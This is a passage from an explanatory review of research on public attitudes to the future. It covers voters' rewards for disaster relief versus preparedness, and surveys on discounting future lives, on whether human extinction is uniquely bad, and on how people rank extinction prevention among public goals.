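The Longtermism Beliefs Scale never mentions a sacrifice, and Syropoulos, Law and Young note that fewer people might count as longtermists if it made the trade-offs explicit. Law et al. could check this because the 499 people who weighed ten later lives against one also filled in the scale. Higher scorers chose the later lives more often, but scores explained only about 9% of the variation between people in how often they did. When the later lives were 100 years away and the chance of saving them varied, scores had no clear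 relation to how much uncertainty people would accept.

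## Support for paying now to prevent later disasters

Voters can agree that future people matter without spending anything, but preventing a disaster takes money now, and politicians have to persuade voters to pay. If voters discount later harms heavily, they should support prevention less than relief after a disaster. American elections can test this with votes that have real consequences, because presidents spend money on both prevention and relief.

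### Votes after relief and after preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost all of the 3,141 counties in the United States. For each county, they added up what the federal government spent in the three years before each election on relief after disasters, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and on preparedness beforehand, such as flood control or earthquake planning. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent about 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness, an average of $3.05 billion a year compared with $195 million.

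Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections, since a county on the Florida coast differs from one in Iowa in its politics as well as its weather. They removed national swings in the vote and controlled for disaster damage and for how well the president's party had done in the county at the previous election. This let them test whether the party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual.

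Healy and Malhotra found that when disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. They found no gain from preparedness spending, and their margin of error allows for a gain of at most about 0.1 points from the same increase.

However, only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while money for shared purposes such as clearing debris had no detectable effect. Almost all preparedness spending also goes to shared purposes, and only 0.4% of it reached individuals. Voters may therefore have rewarded relief more than preparedness partly because they reward direct payments more than public projects such as levees. Too few households received preparedness grants to show whether voters would reward those.

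Relief spending does not always win votes either. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still lost heavily in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that news coverage of the bungled early response mattered more to voters than the later spending.

### What a preparedness dollar averts

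Healy and Malhotra also estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, a figure that later writers on disaster policy often repeat. They first compared each county's damage with its preparedness spending over the two previous election cycles. A 1% increase in spending was associated with a 0.105% reduction in damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million. The extra spending cost $6.7 million, which works out to $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar in a single cycle.

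A levee lasts longer than one four-year cycle, but it wears out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% wear and 4% interest a year, so the benefit in each cycle is worth about 68% as much as in the one before. The benefits are worth $5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on, which add up to about $15.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is very imprecise. Given the margin of error on the 0.105% alone, the total could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The calculation also overstates the effect in places that spend little. Healy and Malhotra measured spending as the logarithm of one plus dollars spent per person, so that counties with no spending would count as zero. In a county that spends $1 per person, a 1% increase raises this measure by only half as much as the calculation assumes. They also point out that governments probably fund the most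 urgent projects first, so an additional dollar would achieve less than the average one. But the estimate covers only property and crops, not the deaths and injuries that preparedness prevents.

The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* cites expert estimates that each dollar spent on preparedness returns $4 to $15. Even at $4, preparedness would be a very good investment, and it would be costly if voters failed to reward it.

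### Whether voters want prevention

Voters who ignore preparedness may be impatient, and care less about harm that is years away. They may doubt that the government will deliver what it promises. Or they may not notice successful prevention, since a prevented flood does not make the news. Impatient voters would reject prevention even if they knew what it achieved and trusted the people in charge. Doubtful voters would accept it from a government they trusted, and voters who had not noticed it would reward it once they heard about it.

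Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) tested the last prediction in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, and asked whether government should put prevention or relief first. In 2021, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Support was also slightly higher for more spending on prevention than on relief, although the question warned that taxes might have to rise.

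Gilens and colleagues then described a governor running for re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters, or had declined to do so. Spending more on prevention improved the governor's chances 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief. Each respondent judged four versions of the governor, which could have prompted them to compare, but the result was the same when the researchers looked only at the first version each person saw.

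This is nearly the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found in real elections, most likely because the survey told people what the governor had done. Few voters know how much a president has spent on flood control in their county, but people who receive a relief payment know about it. The experiment shows that voters can value prevention when they hear about it, but not how they would vote in a campaign that also involved jobs, crime and party loyalty, or if they actually had to pay the taxes in the question.

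Ballot measures are a better test of support for prevention, because the ballot tells voters about the project. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which legislators asked voters to approve spending on disaster preparedness alone. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all the spending referendums that legislators put to voters. Eleven referendums are too few to establish that prevention is especially popular, and politicians may have held some of the votes soon after a disaster. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control. Majorities in Los Angeles and Orange counties voted for it, although most of the money was for levees elsewhere in the state.

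This attention fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The survey questions differed slightly, but not enough to explain such a large drop.

Governments can also make prevention more visible. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in prevention. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this result as only suggestive because the agency did not choose the communities at random.

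Politicians' beliefs about voters may make the problem worse. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly thought their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise a new levee, so voters do not hear about it or reward it, which seems to confirm the belief.

Another experiment, by the political scientists Bechtel and Mannino, asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median person gave 48% to preparedness. The actual federal share from 1985 to 2010 was 3%, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), an article about their work. Experiencing disasters did not make people more supportive of preparedness, and the article attributes opposition to a lack of information about its advantages.

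### Doubt that government will deliver

People who know about a policy may still doubt that its benefits will arrive. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) tested this with a survey experiment on Social Security, the American public pension system. Like disaster prevention, the policy in the experiment involved a cost now to avoid a larger loss later.

An earlier paper, *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), describes the experiment most fully. It covers the first of two waves, in which 1,067 Americans read that the pension system would run short of money, and that taxes would then rise by $300 a year and benefits fall by the same amount. A reform could prevent this with a much smaller tax rise and benefit cut starting immediately. Jacobs and Matthews randomly varied whether the shortfall would come in 5, 10 or 40 years.

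Average support for the reform was 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the shortfall was 5 years away, support was about 10 points higher than when it was 40 years away and 5 points higher than when it was 10 years away. The 10-point gap is moderate, about as large as the gap between people with and without a college degree. It may understate the effect of a 40-year delay, because many people did not believe the date they read. The median person in the 40-year group expected the shortfall to start in 20 years.

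One reason to prefer the earlier benefit is its higher yield. The same saving yields about 15% a year if it starts in 5 years but only about 2% if it starts in 40. Jacobs and Matthews showed some respondents versions with larger later savings, which kept the yield constant. The effect of the delay hardly changed, so people seem to have reacted to the date rather than the yield.

Jacobs and Matthews then compared distrustful people, who thought the government wastes a lot of tax money, with more trusting people, who thought it wastes less. Among the distrustful, willingness to pay the costs was 18 points lower when the benefit was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away. The delay made no detectable difference among the more trusting.

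That result is less decisive than it looks, because it came after several tests that found no such pattern. The effect of delay did not vary with people's answers to a standard set of questions about trust in government, or to questions about whether officials are dishonest or serve special interests. It varied only with their answers to the question about waste, and clearly only for willingness to pay. The 18-point figure also comes from the respondents who had read no reassurance that the plan would work. Jacobs and Matthews could not assign people to trust the government, so those who trust it may differ in other ways, such as being more patient.

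The published article adds a second wave of interviews from the summer of 2008 and supports the same explanation. It reports that people doubted whether such a policy would work and whether politicians would keep to it, and finds little sign of impatience. In a later summary for general readers, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), Jacobs and Matthews write that describing the reform as a "simple matter of bookkeeping" significantly reduced the effect of delay. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between trusting and distrustful people, because the people who read the reassurance were chosen at random.

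Follow-up studies varied how the money would be managed. Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment if the law reserved the revenue for those purposes in a trust fund. They were also much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, conclude that support for public investment depends on whether people have reason to believe the promised benefits will come.

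The survey on disaster prevention seems to contradict them, since a strong majority of people with low trust in government also wanted to put prevention before relief. But the same government would provide both, so people who distrust it have a reason to keep their money but no strong reason to choose one over the other. In that survey, people with low trust were less keen to increase spending on prevention than to put it ahead of relief. Doubt therefore probably matters more when voters decide how much to pay in total than when they decide how to divide a budget.

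Voters' doubts about politicians add to the probability discounting seen in choices about lives. These doubts grow with delay, because each election between the payment and the benefit gives someone another chance to spend the money on something else.

### Benefits that arrive after the voter's death

Impatience can be selfish, with people supporting only policies whose benefits they will live to see. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, looked for this in a survey of 2,405 British adults, about 800 in each of three age groups. Each person chose eight times between two policies for saving British lives. The policies varied at random in cost (£10 million to £500 million), lives saved (500 to 100,000), subject (such as healthcare or natural disasters), and how long the benefits would take to arrive.

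Half the respondents read that the benefits would come within their lifetime, shortly after it or long after it. They were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that paid off shortly after their death than one that paid off while they were alive, and 14 points less likely to choose one that paid off long after. The other half read how many years away the benefits were. If people cared mainly about benefits they would live to see, their support should have dropped sharply once the delay extended past their expected death, and fallen little after that.

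| Age group | Delay that passes the end of expected life | Drop in support | Drop per decade | Drop between 65 and 100 years | Drop per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 50 to 65 years | 4 points | 2.7 | 12 points | 3.4 |
| 35–54 | 30 to 50 years | 7 points | 3.5 | 10 points | 2.9 |
| 55 and over | 10 to 30 years | 10 points | 5.0 | 8 points | 2.3 |

Barnfield compared the drops in support and found nothing special about the end of life. However, the intervals differ in length, and the drops per decade, shown in the table, make this less clear for the oldest group. Their support fell about twice as fast between 10 and 30 years as between 65 and 100. But it also fell by 9 points between 30 and 50 years, or 4.5 per decade, when most of them would already have died. The decline slows gradually as the delay grows, much as discount rates for lives do, with no sudden drop at death. A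 follow-up survey, in which people estimated how long they would live, found the same pattern.

The number of lives saved mattered much more than the delay. People clearly preferred a policy that would save 100,000 lives in the far future to one that would save 500 in their lifetime. That is 200 later lives for each earlier one, a trade the median respondent in the American polls of the early 1990s would have accepted even for a delay of a century. People could therefore discount future lives substantially and still favor preventing a distant disaster if it were large enough.

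Barnfield suggests that uncertainty explains the remaining preference for earlier benefits. The experiment did not vary uncertainty, so it cannot show whether people were uncertain about later benefits or simply preferred society to benefit sooner. The results do count against plain self-interest as the explanation, at least in choices where nobody pays anything. Concern for everyone's welfare, attention to the future, political views and being a parent also made little difference.

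### Whether a longer outlook raises support

Comparing parents with other people at one moment may hide an effect of becoming a parent, because the two groups differ in age, income and much else. *Valuing the Future* (2024) instead uses interviews with the same 9,500 Americans in 2010, 2012 and 2014. It compares changes in the views of the 187 who had or adopted their first child during that time with changes among similar people who remained childless.

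Becoming a parent raised the share of people who wanted immediate action on climate change by 4.3 percentage points, in a sample where about 54% already did. Future parents' views had not begun to shift before the child arrived, and people who were already parents showed no similar change. Two survey experiments lengthened people's time horizons and raised their support for climate policy. In one, Americans thought about children and read about global warming as a problem for future generations. In the other, parents wrote about their own children.

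The 4.3-point rise is modest and based on fewer than 200 new parents. Parenthood also changes many things at once, though the study finds no sign that attitudes to risk or general political outlook explain the result. The climate change question mentioned no cost, but the experiments did set a budget. Parents may have been thinking only of the decades in which their own child will live, so the result is weak evidence of how people weigh generations they have no tie to.

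*Valuing the Future* also reviews earlier studies of whether patience predicts support for policies, and the results are mixed. In one study, more patient people favoured larger investments in disaster preparedness. In another, patience predicted support for delayed local projects but not for more complex policies. Part of the difficulty is that the usual measures of patience also pick up attitudes to risk, as *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* points out.

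The clearest evidence for impatience concerns costs. *A tragedy of the horizons*, a study of carbon taxes, found that public support was highest for taxes that would start a few years later, and higher for reaching carbon neutrality by 2050 than for halving emissions by 2030. People's discount rates, measured separately, explained a large part of these preferences. Returning the revenue to citizens as a dividend made an immediate tax politically feasible. People who want to postpone a tax may care just as much as others about the damage it would prevent.

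### A game in which each group can ruin the next

In real politics, unwillingness to pay is hard to separate from doubt and ignorance, but a laboratory game can remove most of both by fixing the rules in advance. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand, Peysakhovich and Nowak (2014) had groups of five people play as successive generations. Each group shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the players took no more than half of it. Otherwise, every later group got nothing.

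A player who took the fair share of 10 gave up real money for strangers who could never repay it. Most players held back, but when players decided individually, groups almost always emptied the pool, mainly because a minority took far more than their share. So a resource can collapse even when most people are willing to pay something for those who come later.

Hauser and colleagues then let each group vote on how much to take. Every player proposed an amount, and each received the median proposal. Groups that voted this way consistently preserved the pool. The vote let a cooperative majority restrain the few who wanted to take too much, and it reassured people who would hold back only if others did too. Voting no longer protected the pool when it bound only some of the players, because the others could still take as much as they liked.

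Prevention was easier in the game than it is in politics. The stakes were small, the next group played soon afterwards, and everybody knew exactly how much restraint was enough. Players also didn't have to worry that an official would spend the saved units on something else. The game's result fits the finding that Americans will pay more into a trust fund legally reserved for one purpose, because such a fund also limits what later officials can take.

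## Whether people judge human extinction to be uniquely bad

In the game about a shared pool, a group that took too much left every later group with nothing. Human extinction would leave no later groups at all. In the surveys about life-saving programmes, humanity survived whichever programme a respondent chose, and the choice affected only who died and when. To learn how much people care about humanity's survival itself, researchers have to compare how people judge a disaster that ends humanity with how they judge one that does not.

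### Parfit's three outcomes

The comparison they use comes from Derek Parfit, the philosopher who defended discounting within a single life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is clearly the best of these and the death of everyone the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99% war, or between the 99% war and the death of everyone.

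He guessed that most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater". He argued that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Suppose civilisation is 5,000 years old and could last a billion years. If that whole history took a single day, less than half a second would have passed. A war that killed 99% of today's 8 billion people would leave 80 million survivors who could continue that history, while a war that killed everyone would end it.

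Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total amount of happiness, would agree because extinction would prevent all future happy lives. People who care little about totals but value science, art and progress towards a just world would agree because the greatest achievements of these kinds probably lie in future centuries. A person can therefore share Parfit's conclusion without thinking that it is good in itself for more people to be born.

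In the sense psychologists have since adopted, extinction is uniquely bad if the step from near-extinction to extinction is worse than the step from no disaster to near-extinction. Someone who counts only deaths will disagree, since a war that kills 99% of people causes 99 times as many deaths as killing the remaining 1%. Psychologists tested Parfit's guess about most people 35 years after he made it.

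### What the public answered

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Asked how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it, these participants averaged 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Later surveys found much the same. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States in 2022 and 2024, and in China in 2023, about extinction within the next 100 years. Between 66% and 70% of each sample called it bad, 7% to 9% called it good, and the rest said neither. The share calling it bad was lower than the earlier survey's 78%, but that survey offered only "bad" and "not bad", without a middle option.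 When Americans rated the badness of extinction from 1 to 7, the averages were almost identical, at 5.6 in both studies.

To test Parfit's guess, Schubert and colleagues recruited 1,251 British adults through Prolific and divided them at random into five groups. The 257 people in the control group read about three outcomes:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
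- a catastrophe that immediately kills 100% of the world's population

Schubert and colleagues changed Parfit's wording in three ways. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations of its own. They left out the nuclear war because they saw no need to specify one. They also lowered the share of the population killed from 99% to 80% so that people would find it easier to believe that humanity could recover.

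Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. In the control group, 213 people (83%) ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst. Only these people went on to the next question, which asked whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Fifty of the 213 (23%) chose the difference between 80% and 100%, and so judged extinction to be uniquely bad. Parfit had predicted that most people would not.

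The other four groups answered the same two questions about altered versions of the scenario. One group read about catastrophes that killed zebras instead of people. Another read about catastrophes that killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. A third read the original outcomes with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. They were told that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, but would have no future if everyone died.

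The last group read that without a catastrophe, humanity would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", free of war, crime and depression. They also read that if 80% of people died, humanity would recover and reach the same future, but if everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever.

Schubert and colleagues repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They also gave the original and very good future versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered the most important cause to be reducing the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. For each group, the table shows what share of the people who gave the expected ranking judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

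| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term consequences pointed out | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

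A few of the test statistics reported for the British study do not match the number of people who gave each answer, so the percentages are more reliable. The differences from the original version are statistically significant, with two exceptions. Among Americans, the rise from 19% to 29% for sterility narrowly missed the usual threshold. Among people devoted to reducing the risk, the rise from 86% to 95% for the very good future fell well short of it.

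### Attention to the victims and neglect of the lost future

Schubert and colleagues give two main reasons why so few people found extinction uniquely bad in the original version. People feel strongly for those who die, and a catastrophe that kills 80% of people has almost as many victims as one that kills everyone. People also tend not to think about the future that extinction would prevent.

The zebra and sterility versions tested the first explanation by making the immediate harm seem less bad. People feel less for a dying zebra than for a dying person, and sterility is less terrible than death. As predicted, more people found extinction uniquely bad in both versions.

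But most participants in both countries still did not judge extinction uniquely bad in the sterility version, where nobody dies and only universal sterility ends humanity. In Britain 53% of participants, and in America 71%, thought the step from no sterility to 80% was bigger than the step from 80% to everyone. Losing the chance to have children is a serious harm, so some of them may still have been thinking of the victims. Others may have compared only the percentages, since the gap between 0 and 80 is four times the gap between 80 and 100. That shortcut would give the same answer for people, zebras or anything else, and none of the five versions rules it out.

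The reminder about long-term consequences was a test of the second explanation. It told participants nothing they could not have worked out from the original question, but it raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. Some participants may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. If the whole rise was genuine, neglect of the future accounts for about a third of the British participants who did not find extinction uniquely bad, and about a quarter of the Americans. The rest would presumably give the same answer after thinking about the future.

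The very good future had the largest effect, but it is the hardest to interpret because the text changed several things at once. Participants read that the future would be long and wonderful, that humanity would certainly recover from the 80% catastrophe, and that extinction would destroy all knowledge and culture. In a talk on the results, Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, called this version very strong and doubted that quite as many people would agree with a weaker one. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions evaluations of research, compared the text to leading a witness, though it accepted that people are evidently not very resistant to the argument. It also questioned how much quick, hypothetical answers from Prolific users can show about the general public.

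Expectations about the future probably do matter, however. In the survey of 183 Americans, people who expected a better future tended to judge extinction as worse, with a correlation of 0.51. On average, they expected the future to be about as good as the present. In an earlier survey that Schubert described in the talk, people expected it to be slightly worse. He saw this pessimism as good news for anyone hoping to change opinions, because information can change a mistaken forecast more easily than a moral conviction.

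Schubert and colleagues also suggest that careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view. In both the British and American samples, participants were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad if they scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind. The link was modest, with an odds ratio of 1.2 in the United States. High scorers may also be better at following an unusual question, or more likely to have heard the argument before, so the correlation does not show that reflection would change anyone's mind.

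The answers from people devoted to reducing extinction risk are even harder to interpret. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through the newsletter of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible, and through social media groups about these risks. The researchers suggest that judging extinction to be uniquely bad may be a key motive for taking up the cause. Taking up the cause may also lead people to that judgment, because Parfit's comparison is well known in the movement and many participants had probably read it. Their answers do show that the question can detect a real difference in moral outlook.

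### How this differs from discounting by date

The people Schubert and colleagues describe have not thought about future lives, which is different from discounting them, where a person considers them and gives them less weight. Both can lead to the same answer. But in the question about three outcomes, the catastrophe that kills 80% and the one that kills everyone both happen immediately, so respondents cannot prefer one because it is further away. They can disagree only about how much it matters that humanity continues.

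Discounting could still affect the answer, because extinction would also prevent the lives of people who would be born later. In a world of 8 billion, the 80% catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Extinction is therefore uniquely bad only if the lost future is worth more than 4.8 billion present lives. Suppose 100 million people would be born each year if humanity survived, and a respondent counts each of them as a full loss except for the discount.

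A simple formula with an early halving and a 3% yearly decline roughly matches the American polls. Under this formula, an endless series of births is worth only about 1.6 billion present lives, so a respondent who discounts this way would not find extinction uniquely bad, even after careful thought. But the hyperbolic curve that Cropper and colleagues fitted to the same polls falls much more slowly over long periods. Under that curve, future births are worth more than 4.8 billion present lives if humanity lasts for roughly another 100,000 years. We cannot tell from the polls which formula is right for such distant dates, so discount rates alone do not predict how people should answer.

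Two experimental results suggest that discounting by date is not the main reason for the public's answers. First, the reminder about long-term consequences more than doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. If people had already considered the future and discounted it, the reminder should have made little difference. Second, a much larger share found extinction uniquely bad when the species was zebras, although zebras and people born in a century are equally distant in time.

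Whether people have overlooked the future or care less about it matters for anyone trying to win support for preventing extinction. Pointing out the future may change the minds of those who have overlooked it, but those who have considered it and care less about it need a moral argument.

### The excluded answers and the chance of recovery

The percentages in the table leave out everyone who ranked the three outcomes in an unexpected order. In the talk, Schubert put this group at about 10%. When asked about them afterward, he attributed their answers to the odd responses that every online survey attracts. But in the published data, they made up 17% of the British control group and 34% of the Oxford students who answered the original version.

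Carelessness probably doesn't explain the rankings given by a third of a group of Oxford students. Some may have thought that the survivors of a catastrophe that killed 80% of people would suffer so much that extinction would be better. Others may have thought that the planet would be better off without people. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 7% to 9% of people called extinction good, so such rankings are not necessarily mistakes.

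Counting everyone who ranked the outcomes unexpectedly as not finding extinction uniquely bad lowers the share who find it uniquely bad to 19% in Britain, 16% in the United States and 24% among the students. The students then differ little from the general public. In the version with a very good future, the shares fall to 67%, 60% and 65%. The majority answer in the original version therefore does not depend on excluding these people, and if anything, excluding them makes Parfit's view look more popular than it is.

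Changing 99% to 80% probably had a similar effect. In Parfit's version, near-extinction kills 7.92 billion of 8 billion people, so extinction is uniquely bad only if the lost future is worth more than 7.84 billion lives. With 80%, the threshold is 4.8 billion. People who weigh deaths against the future should therefore find it harder to agree with Parfit when the question uses 99%.

What people believe about recovery also matters. The original question did not mention it, and Schubert acknowledged in the talk that some people may think humanity would never recover if 80% died. Let F be the value of humanity's future in billions of present lives, and p the chance of recovery after the 80% catastrophe. If failing to recover means losing the whole future, the two steps are worth

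no catastrophe to 80% dying: 6.4 + (1 − p)F

80% dying to everyone dying: 1.6 + pF

The second line exceeds the first only if (2p − 1)F is greater than 4.8. A person who thinks the chance of recovery is 50% or lower can therefore never find extinction uniquely bad, however much they value the future, because they expect the 80% catastrophe to destroy at least half of the future's value. Someone who puts the chance of recovery at 60% would have to value the future at more than 24 billion present lives to find extinction uniquely bad.

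Some participants who cared a great deal about humanity's future may therefore have given the majority answer because they doubted that humanity would recover from near-extinction. The reminder about long-term consequences described recovery as possible, and only the version with a very good future described it as certain. Part of that version's large effect may come from this certainty rather than from the promise of happiness. Researchers could test this by telling participants that humanity would certainly recover, without describing the future.

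### Whether people who may never exist count

Schubert and colleagues think the majority answer is partly an oversight and may not reflect people's considered views. But some philosophers would give the same answer after long reflection. They hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who is never born cannot be worse off. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, extinction is bad because of the people it kills, and the billions who would never be born do not make it worse.

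*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ordinary people share this neutrality. In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. They rated how much better or worse adding one more person would make the world, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant no change. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.1, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.1.

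In a second experiment, 369 people rated the addition of one person either to an empty world or to a world of 10 billion people. They thought an extra happy person improved both worlds, rating the addition 5.6 for the empty world and 4.7 for the full one. Caviola and colleagues also cite a survey by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Only 15% of respondents thought the child's suffering would matter to the decision but its happiness would not. Strict neutrality about adding happy people therefore seems to be a minority view.

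However, rating the addition of one extremely happy person, with no trade-off, is much easier than weighing possible people against existing ones. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. People who agreed more strongly also tended to judge extinction to be bad, but the correlation was only 0.22.

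If people added up the value of all possible future lives, even a small weight on each would make extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain at least 10^16 human lives. To outweigh 4.8 billion present lives, each future life would need to count about one two-millionth as much as a present life. The majority must therefore either not be adding up lives in this way or have a much smaller future in mind.

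Another experiment by Caviola and colleagues suggests that people do not value a population simply by adding up its members' happiness. In it, 789 people compared civilisations that would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. Among those who read that the inhabitants were all equally happy, the average participant preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, and slightly preferred 10 million to 1 million, but preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. The median ideal size in this group was 1.5 million. Some participants worried about crowding despite the instructions, so their answers may partly reflect practical doubts.

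Extra people also counted for little in a survey of 198 Britons described in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*. Given a choice between 2 million people living for 100 years and 64 million living for 75 years, 69% preferred the smaller population, even though the larger one would have had 24 times as many years of life. The survey was about lifespan rather than human survival, but the answers fit the same pattern.

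Most people thus seem to think that happy lives add something to the world, but that the benefit of having more of them soon runs out. This conflicts with the utilitarian reason for finding extinction uniquely bad, which depends on the enormous number of future lives, but not with the other reason Parfit gave, that extinction would end science, art and moral progress. Coleman and colleagues asked people to rate possible reasons why extinction would be bad. The three that people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die.

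### The wish for humanity to continue

People may also want humanity to continue for its own sake, apart from how many people live or how happy they are. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tested this in a conference poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, by holding the total number of people and the total happiness constant. One humanity had 1 million people alive at a time for 300,000 years, and the other had 1 billion alive at a time for 300 years. Both contain 300 billion years of human life, so a person who cares only about total happiness has no reason to prefer either. Participants preferred the smaller humanity that lasted longer.

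This result supports the idea that people want humanity to continue, but the two options differed in population size as well as duration. Participants in Caviola and colleagues' study preferred a civilisation of 1 billion to one of 10 billion even when both lasted equally long, and their median ideal was close to the 1 million people in the longer-lasting humanity. Some people in the poster's study may therefore have chosen that option because it was less crowded. Others may have disliked the thought of humanity ending in 300 years because they could imagine their own descendants dying. A test with populations of equal size could separate these motives, although the longer-lasting humanity would then contain more people in total.

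Two other findings suggest that people really do want humanity to continue. In a 2024 survey, Coleman and colleagues found that people on average considered extinction bad whether or not it involved suffering, though they thought a painful extinction worse. When Caviola and colleagues asked for the ideal size of a civilisation whose inhabitants were all unhappy, the median answer was 100 people, not zero. The researchers suggest that some participants may have wanted humanity to continue even if everyone was miserable, though participants may also have found it odd to give zero as an ideal size.

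A person can want humanity to continue and still deny that extinction is uniquely bad, if they think the loss of humanity's future matters less than 4.8 billion deaths. The two-step question asks only which difference is greater, so someone who gives humanity's future no weight and someone who values it at 4 billion lives would give the same answer. A survey that varied the share killed in the near-extinction catastrophe would be more informative. If a respondent who expects humanity to recover from that catastrophe thinks extinction is uniquely bad when it kills 55% of people but not when it kills 60%, then they consider the loss of humanity's future as bad as the deaths of between 10% and 20% of the world's population.

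### What the judgment means for prevention

Schubert and colleagues suggest that the public's answers could partly explain why society spends so little on reducing the risk of extinction. The explanation is incomplete, because the deaths alone would be a strong reason to act. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Most participants in these studies did say that humanity should prevent extinction, but they ranked prevention below several everyday public goals, which suggests that other beliefs and feelings hold back their support.

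The judgment more clearly affects which disasters people want to prevent. Someone who counts only deaths would consider a 1% chance of extinction as bad as a 1.25% chance of a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and would be just as willing to pay for measures against either. Someone who shares Parfit's view would accept a much larger chance of the 80% catastrophe to avoid a 1% chance of extinction. A campaign that relies on the loss of humanity's whole future therefore has to persuade most of its audience of a moral view they do not express by default, whereas a campaign about billions of deaths appeals to a concern they already have.

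## How highly people rank preventing extinction

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but preventing it competes with hospitals, schools and police for government money. Coleman and colleagues also asked how preventing extinction compares with these other goals. Their five studies covered 2,147 people, 143 in China and the rest in the United States.

### Agreeing with a goal and ranking it

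In July 2022, Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risks of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", and 62.7% agreed. The median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on reducing these risks and should spend 11%.

In March 2024, they asked 251 other Americans to rank eight goals. Preventing extinction came sixth.

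| Goal | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.6 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.8 |
| Improving education | 3.5 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.2 |
| Improving law and order | 5.1 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.3 |
| Improving transportation | 5.9 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.7 |

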